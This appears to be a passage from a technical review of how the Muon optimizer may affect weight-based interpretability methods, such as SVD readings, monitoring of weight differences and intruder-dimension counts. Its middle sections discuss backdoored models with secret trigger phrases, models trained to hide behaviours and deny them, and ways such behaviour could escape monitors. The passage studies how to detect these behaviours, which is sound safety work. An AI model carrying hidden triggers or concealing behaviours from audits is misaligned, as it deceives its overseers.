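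The lists differed widely between models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, separate directions covered formal specifications, software engineering and Chinese characters. The most coherent direction in Gemma-2-2B consisted of English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s that looks like an f. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most coherent directions consisted of Korean characters, and several others contained vocabulary that Miyashita judged unfit to print. Those directions were present before and after instruction training. Miyashita proposes using the method as a routine safety check before a model is released.

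| Model | Largest singular value | Second | Twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.7 | 107.2 | about 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.4 | 22.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.8 | 11.4 | 5.1 |

Gemma and Qwen2.5 predate Muon, and Miyashita doesn't say which optimizer trained GPT-OSS-120B. The differences between these models show that unembedding spectra can differ considerably even without Muon.

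In Qwen, the second through twentieth singular values are nearly tied, each on average only about 2.6% smaller than the one before. Several directions that held brackets and punctuation in the base model held words from several languages after instruction training. Miyashita interprets this as training having reassigned the directions, but with gaps this small, a modest change in the weights could also have mixed neighbouring ones. Comparing the spaces spanned by the top 20 directions in the two versions would distinguish these explanations.

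Miyashita's coherence score, the average cosine between the unembedding vectors of the listed tokens, also depends on the spectrum. Tokens at the top of a direction's list share a component along that direction, and this component is larger when the singular value is larger. The leading directions therefore score high partly because of their large singular values, and a matrix with a flatter spectrum would score lower even if its word lists were just as sensible. The code also reads only one end of each list, although the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary.

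Muon can still affect the unembedding indirectly, because the hidden layers produce its input. Shehper and Vaswani found that the unembedding's spectrum responded differently to overfitting depending on which optimizer trained the rest of the network. Models that depart from the usual split between optimizers, such as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, need to be checked separately.

### Monitoring a fine-tuned model through its weight difference

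Developers often fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a narrower task. If both versions are public, anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones and decompose the difference, ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to detect behaviour that fine-tuning added, without needing the fine-tuning data:

1. Subtract the weights of every attention output matrix and feed-forward output matrix.
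2. Keep the top 20 output directions of each difference, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary text through the fine-tuned model and record the smallest and largest cosine between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

They tested this on models with backdoors, in which a secret trigger phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests. Across nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the outputs produced with the trigger and under 1% of benign inputs. It also detected 36% to 95% of questions on topics that models had been trained to forget.

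The order of the directions needn't be exactly right for this to work, but the relevant direction must be among the top 20. In one poisoned model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth in its matrix. If a full fine-tuning run produced a difference with 4,096 equal singular values, any 20 directions would capture on average 0.5% of the squared length of what the trigger adds. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources, restricts the difference to a product BA of two thin matrices. If BA has rank 20 or less, the top 20 directions include the whole difference, even if its nonzero singular values are equal.

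Watching more directions to compensate would allow more false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan show that after n − 1 ordinary samples, the false-alarm rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n, because each direction has a chance of up to 2/n of reaching a new minimum or maximum. Watching all 4,096 directions instead of 20 would make this limit about 200 times higher. They also decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, so subtracting the base weights matters even without Muon.

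The LessWrong post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* relies on a steep spectrum even more heavily, because its method keeps only the top singular direction of each LoRA difference. The post uses AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. Each model, reduced to that one direction, answers 15 questions about itself, and a second model reads the answers and gets ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The method succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models that had learned the behaviour from written documents, but for only 18% to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations.

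Stable ranks were mostly between 1 and 2 in the document-trained models and tended to be higher in the others. In another model, with 52 trained-in biases and much higher stable ranks, one direction revealed none of the biases, while three directions revealed three. This fits the idea that the method needs one dominant direction, but AuditBench is confounded because the document-trained models already confessed more often before the training against confession (59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models).

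### Why Muon can flatten a difference more than the weights

Each Muon update has nearly equal singular values, but the weights can still develop uneven ones when thousands of steps reinforce the same few directions. The difference between fine-tuned and base weights contains only the updates from a fairly short run, so its singular values have less time to become uneven.

Individual updates have a much flatter spectrum with Muon than with AdamW. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures both in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The stable rank of the applied update, divided by its maximum, averaged 0.015 with AdamW and about 0.6 with Muon. The same ratio for the momentum was only 0.005 with AdamW and 0.0014 with Muon, so the flatness of Muon's updates came from orthogonalization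 and not from the task.

For the accumulated difference, the best evidence comes from vision models. In *When Muon Meets Task Interference*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight tasks separately and then added the weight differences together. They estimated how much each singular direction of one task's difference disturbs the model's outputs on another task. The top 10% of directions accounted for 63.5% of the total estimated disturbance with AdamW and 29.0% with Muon, and the combined models were up to 5.0 percentage points more accurate with Muon. Muon's share is still above the 10% that a flat curve would give, although Liu, Yin and colleagues describe its curve as nearly flat. Disturbance also depends on the other task's gradients, so these figures describe the spectrum only indirectly.

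In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured singular values directly while fine-tuning RoBERTa-Base on a sentiment task and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on instructions. They applied rank-8 LoRA to the query and value matrices. With Muon, all eight singular values of the LoRA product grew at nearly the same rate, and the effective rank stayed close to 8, its maximum. With AdamW, the singular values grew evenly in some matrices, but in others the largest grew faster than the rest.

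The result is surprising because Muon orthogonalizes the updates to the two factors separately, and a product can have a much steeper spectrum than its factors. Kang and colleagues explain it with a simplified problem in which the product has to match a fixed target matrix. When training starts from very small values, the two factors line up with the target's singular directions. Each singular value of the product is then approximately aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are singular values of the two factors. Muon increases every aᵢ and bᵢ at the same speed, so the product's singular values grow together, roughly as the square of the training time. Ordinary gradient descent would learn the target's largest singular values first.

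In this simplified problem, the flatness is temporary. A direction stops growing when it reaches its target, so directions with small targets stop first and those with large targets keep growing. One example has target singular values of 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. Early in training, all five learned values are equal, but once training converges, the top direction holds 64% of the energy. A Muon fine-tune might therefore be hard to read at an early checkpoint and easier later. The two language models showed no such late separation during their runs.

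"LoRA with Muon" can also mean several things. *LoRA meets Riemannion* (2025) describes the simplest version, which applies Muon to each factor. Many pairs of factors give the same ΔW, but the result of this method depends on which pair is used. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) points out that LoRA generally can't reproduce the step Muon would take on the full matrix, and derives an approximation to it. Anyone who reports the spectrum of a Muon-trained LoRA product should say which version produced it.

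None of these studies tests whether monitoring or rank-1 auditing still works. The auditing method would probably work poorly. If eight singular values are nearly equal, the top direction holds about an eighth of the energy and could be almost any mixture of the eight directions. Repeating the backdoor experiments with only the fine-tuning optimizer changed to Muon would test this directly.

### Intruder dimensions

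Fine-tuning can also change the singular directions of the full weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA often adds strong directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that resemble none of the old ones. To count them, they compute the SVD before and after fine-tuning and compare each of the top ten new directions with all the old ones. A new direction is an intruder if its cosine with every old direction is below a threshold ε.

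In LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa, LoRA produced many intruders, while full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Shrinking the intruders' singular values after fine-tuning restored much of the model's original language ability and barely affected performance on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that intruders cause much of the forgetting in these models.

The test assumes that each old direction is well defined. Suppose five old singular values are nearly equal, and a small update mixes their directions evenly. Each new direction then has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each old one. With ε = 0.5 it counts as an intruder, although it lies entirely in the span of the old directions. In a base model with a flat spectrum, ordinary mixing could produce many false intruders. The test could avoid this by measuring how much of a new direction's squared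 length lies in the span of a group of old directions.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears. For a square matrix with p singular values, their formula reduces to

threshold = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²).

Here z is a point slightly above the largest singular value. An intruder should appear when the largest singular value of the scaled LoRA product exceeds the threshold. Across 9,840 single-matrix scans, the full formula came within a factor of two of the observed threshold 82% of the time. Using each adapter's median observed threshold for all its matrices would do about as well, at 83%, but that requires running the scans first (an adapter is a set of LoRA weights). The formula is more useful for predicting which matrices will contain intruders.

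The user must choose how far above the largest singular value to place z. Xie and Alanwar vary this distance from 0.01% to 3% and treat the prediction as meaningless if the typical threshold changes by more than a factor of ten. In the models they tested, all released in 2024 or earlier, the threshold typically changed by a factor of two to four. In an artificial spectrum with half its values within 0.5% of the top, it changed by a factor of 23. For a perfectly flat square matrix, the formula gives thresholds from 0.0002 to 0.059 times the singular value, a factor of about 300. Computing the same sensitivity for Moonlight or Kimi K2 would need only one SVD per matrix.

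Fine-tuning with Muon could also reduce the number of real intruders. If a rank-8 product has equal singular values, each is only 1/√8, or 35%, of what the largest would be if one direction held all the same energy. The whole update could therefore be 2.8 times as large before crossing the threshold. Pretraining the base with Muon might instead make the intruder count misleading. No published work has tested either prediction.

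### Fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon

Most open models come from Adam pretraining, so a fine-tuned model's weights may combine the effects of two optimizers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* examines this by pretraining two 561-million-parameter models, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuning both on Wikipedia text with each optimizer. The figures are perplexity after fine-tuning divided by perplexity before it, so lower is better:

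| Fine-tuning | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Keeping the same optimizer worked better in both columns, and LoRA reduced the penalty for switching. The same happened with Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, it solved 61.7% of test problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, both scores were near 60%. Muon also caused slightly more forgetting. Average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 63.5% to 56.8% with Adam and to 55.4% with Muon.

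For weight-based methods, how far fine-tuning moves the weights matters most. After full fine-tuning on mathematics or code, the cosine distance between the old and new weights was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large with Muon as with Adam. Under LoRA, it was smaller with Muon. The finding that full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders may not carry over to Muon, because the updates can be much larger. This is an inference from distance alone, since the experiments included no count of intruders and no attempt to read the weight differences.

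### Composition and copying scores

Some methods never look at individual singular directions. Elhage and colleagues measure whether a later attention head uses the output of an earlier one by multiplying their circuits together. With Ω = W_QᵀW_K for the QK circuit, V = W_O W_V for the OV circuit, and 1 and 2 marking the earlier and later heads, the scores are:

- Q-composition: ‖Ω₂ᵀV₁‖ / (‖Ω₂‖ ‖V₁‖), when the earlier head affects the later head's queries;
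- K-composition: ‖Ω₂V₁‖ / (‖Ω₂‖ ‖V₁‖), when it affects the keys;
- V-composition: ‖V₂V₁‖ / (‖V₂‖ ‖V₁‖), when it affects the values.

All the norms are Frobenius norms. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score that random matrices would give.

If the two heads' directions are oriented at random relative to each other, the average squared score is 1/d, whatever their spectra look like. With d = 4,096, the typical chance score is 1/64, or about 0.016. What changes with the spectrum is the highest possible score and how much chance scores vary. The highest possible score is

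√(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …),

where the pᵢ and qᵢ are the two circuits' energy shares in descending order. If the top direction holds half the energy in both circuits, the maximum is at least 0.5. If both have 128 equal singular values, it is 1/√128, or 0.088. A score of 0.08 would then indicate an almost perfect match between two flat heads, but only a weak one between two steep heads.

Flat heads also give much more consistent chance scores. In this example, squared scores for randomly oriented pairs vary by about 1% around their average if the heads are flat, but by about 35% if one direction holds half the energy in each head. So a small excess over chance can be meaningful in a flat head. When composition scores are compared between Adam-trained and Muon-trained models, the baseline should come from random rotations of each head's own circuits rather than random matrices of the same shape, because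 only the rotations preserve the spectrum.

The copying score, also from Elhage and colleagues, measures whether a head tends to raise the probability of the token it attends to. With W_E and W_U for the embedding and unembedding matrices, it uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of W_U W_O W_V W_E:

copying score = Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|.

A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative.

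Equal singular values don't determine the signs of the eigenvalues. In two dimensions, the identity matrix, a quarter turn and the identity matrix times −1 all have singular values of one, but their copying scores are 1, 0 and −1. Muon therefore shouldn't push the score in either direction, but it could change how to judge a moderate score. If one eigenvalue dominates, the score is close to 1 or −1 just by chance. If 128 eigenvalues of similar size have random signs and angles, the score will typically be within about 0.09 of zero, so a score of 0.3 would be strong evidence of copying.

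An OV circuit with a flat spectrum can still give uneven eigenvalues here, because the product includes the embedding and unembedding, which are usually trained with AdamW. Gemma-2-2B uses the same matrix for both, and that matrix's top direction has 14.6 times the energy of its second, so one direction could dominate the copying scores of many heads. Also computing the eigenvalues of W_O W_V alone would show whether the score came from the head or the vocabulary matrices.

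WeightWatcher estimates how well trained a layer is from the exponent α of a power law fitted to the layer's largest squared singular values. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) proposes that α approaches 2 in good training, and compares AdamW with Muon on a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. With AdamW, the exponents of all layers dropped quickly, and the first layer's fell below 2. With Muon, the exponents of the first two layers fluctuated between 3 and 6, and those of all layers approached 2 only slowly over 500 epochs, even though accuracy initially rose faster than with AdamW. An exponent of 4 could therefore mean different things under the two optimizers. The comparison is imperfect because the first layer's exponent was fitted with a different procedure for each optimizer.

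### Neurons, bilinear layers and sparse weights

Individual neurons don't depend on the SVD, so they remain well defined even if all the singular values of a feed-forward layer's matrices are equal. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate separately, so rotating those coordinates would change what it computes. Neurons have this advantage over the internal coordinates of an attention head's OV circuit, which one can rotate without changing what the head computes.

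*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some evidence that neurons are also readable. Researchers often use transcoders, which are sparse, learned substitutes for feed-forward layers, because they expect single neurons to respond to many unrelated things. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features matched a single neuron in both their input and output directions. In late layers, these features typically made up around half of all feature activations, and in the Gemma 3 family the share rose from 58% to 83% as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

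The match between transcoder features and neurons is much weaker in early layers, and neurons are poor at representing very specific things. On two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature responded most to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did. Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes might also make neurons more readable, though the nonlinear function creates a bias toward those axes under either optimizer. The optimizer's contribution could be measured by training transcoders on matched Adam and Muon models and counting how many features match neurons in each.

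Bilinear layers remove the nonlinear function and multiply two linear maps together, g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the output along any chosen direction u is then

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights, and λᵢ and vᵢ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit in question. A few per digit were enough to keep accuracy almost unchanged, and the top ones were similar between training runs, with cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on model size.

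This method uses an eigendecomposition instead of an SVD, but the absolute eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are its singular values, so choosing the top eigenvectors still requires Q to have a steep spectrum. Q can be steep even if W and V are flat. Before symmetrization, Q is WᵀDV, where D is a diagonal matrix of the weights that u gives to each neuron. If W and V are orthogonal, the singular values of this product are the absolute values of those weights, so an output that depends on a few neurons still gives a few large singular values. Training the same digit classifier with Muon would test this with little compute.

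Another approach is to train models in which most weights are zero, so that fewer connections need explaining. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked these accounts on new data. They found 17% to 35% of nonzero weights interpretable in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Muon and sparsity are compatible in principle, because a sparse matrix can have a flat spectrum, as the identity matrix does. In practice, orthogonalizing a sparse momentum matrix usually makes many of its zero entries nonzero. The training code would have to zero those entries again after each step, and the spectrum of the remaining update would no longer be exactly flat. How well sparse training works with Muon, and whether the surviving weights are equally interpretable,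 are open questions.

### Learned parameter decomposition

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the company Goodfire and collaborators, introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Like an SVD, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of terms that each read one direction and write one direction. Unlike an SVD, it doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, and it allows more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Training chooses the terms to meet several conditions:

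- together with a small remainder, they add up to the original matrix;
- as few as possible are needed on any particular input;
- the model's output stays the same when one removes any combination of the terms that the input doesn't need.

For the last condition, the method searches for the removals that do the most damage, which makes it harder for the decomposition to succeed by luck. A second network is trained alongside to predict how much each term matters at each token. Goodfire applied this to all the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model and found terms people could interpret, including attention computations spread over several heads.

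This approach should handle equal singular values much better than an SVD. When the earlier "doctor" and "luthier" associations are equally strong, the SVD may return their sum and difference, and both terms would be needed whenever either word appeared. The original associations require only one term at a time, so they satisfy the second condition better, even if their directions overlap. The result depends on the text used for training, because the data could not separate two associations that always occurred together.

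VPD still needs a test on matched models. If Muon-trained models store more rare facts, their decompositions may need more terms in total, more terms per input, or both. The decompositions would then be longer and take more compute, but they wouldn't be wrong.

### A Muon-trained transformer and Fourier analysis

In a few synthetic tasks, researchers can work out which directions to examine from the task. A popular example is modular addition, in which a network learns to compute the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Researchers often analyse the solution with a Fourier transform, which expresses the network's activations as a sum of waves over all pairs (a, b) and doesn't involve ranking singular values.

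*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) applies this analysis to a small transformer with p = 113. The hidden matrices were trained with Muon, and the embeddings and unembedding with AdamW. Keeping only the constant part and the waves that depend on a + b gave 100% accuracy, while removing those waves reduced accuracy to about chance. The analysis therefore works on a Muon-trained model.

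But the result says less than it appears to. Keeping only those waves is the same as replacing each activation h(a, b) by

(1/p) Σ h(a + t, b − t),

an average over all p pairs with the same answer. Janati and colleagues show that this average would give a perfect score even to a lookup table that had memorized the training examples, as long as every answer appeared among them at least once. The filter itself supplies the structure that it seems to find. This problem has nothing to do with Muon and applies equally to Adam-trained networks. Moving the same waves to other frequencies cut accuracy to 2.6%, which shows that the unembedding relies on particular frequencies, although it still doesn't identify the algorithm.

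The trained models also failed in a way that can mislead anyone who reads weights through the unembedding. All nine Muon configurations lost accuracy at some point after learning the general rule, as did four of the seven AdamW configurations that learned it. In five failures that Janati and colleagues examined closely, a single AdamW update to the unembedding caused the drop in accuracy. The old unembedding still worked with the new hidden activations, and newly trained decoders recovered at least 98% accuracy. A word list from such a checkpoint would suggest that the network had lost its knowledge, when only the readout had failed. More accurate arithmetic in the loss calculation prevented such failures in five repeated runs, so numerical error contributed to them along with the choice of optimizer.

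### How the methods compare

| Method | What it relies on | Expected effect of Muon | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of feed-forward matrices | Singular values that stand apart | Inferred: contributions spread over more, less reproducible units | Readings only in GPT-2; flatter feed-forward spectra measured separately |
| Tiled SVD | Strong directions within each block of columns | Inferred: attention-output tiles flatten with the matrix, feed-forward tiles less so | Gemma-2-2B only |
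| SVD of the unembedding | A steep unembedding spectrum | Inferred: small while AdamW trains this matrix | Three models, none known to use Muon |
| Monitoring by the top 20 directions of a difference | New behaviour appearing in those directions | Inferred: may miss behaviour after full fine-tuning; little change for LoRA of rank 20 or less | Flatter updates measured; detection untested |
| Keeping one direction of a difference | One dominant direction | Inferred: likely to fail | Near-equal singular values measured in LoRA products; auditing untested |
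| Intruder dimensions | Well-separated directions in the base model | Inferred: false intruders in flat base models, fewer real ones from flat LoRA products | No Muon test |
| Composition scores | Norms of products | Inferred: same average chance score, lower maximum, less random variation | Algebra only |
| Copying scores | Signs of eigenvalues | Inferred: no bias either way; moderate scores mean more | Algebra only |
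| Power-law exponents | The shape of the spectrum's top end | Measured: much slower approach to 2 | One small digit classifier |
| Neuron-level reading | Coordinates fixed by the nonlinear function | Inferred: small | 13 transcoders, no comparison of optimizers |
| Eigenvectors of bilinear layers | A steep spectrum in Q, not in the weights | Inferred: depends on how many neurons an output uses | No Muon test |
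| Weight-sparse models | Most weights being zero | Inferred: updates fill in zeros, which training must remove | No Muon test |
| Learned parameter decomposition | Few terms needed per input | Inferred: handles ties, but may need more terms | One 67-million-parameter model |
| Fourier analysis | A task with known symmetry | Measured: still runs, but filtered accuracy is weak evidence under any optimizer | Small Muon-trained transformers |
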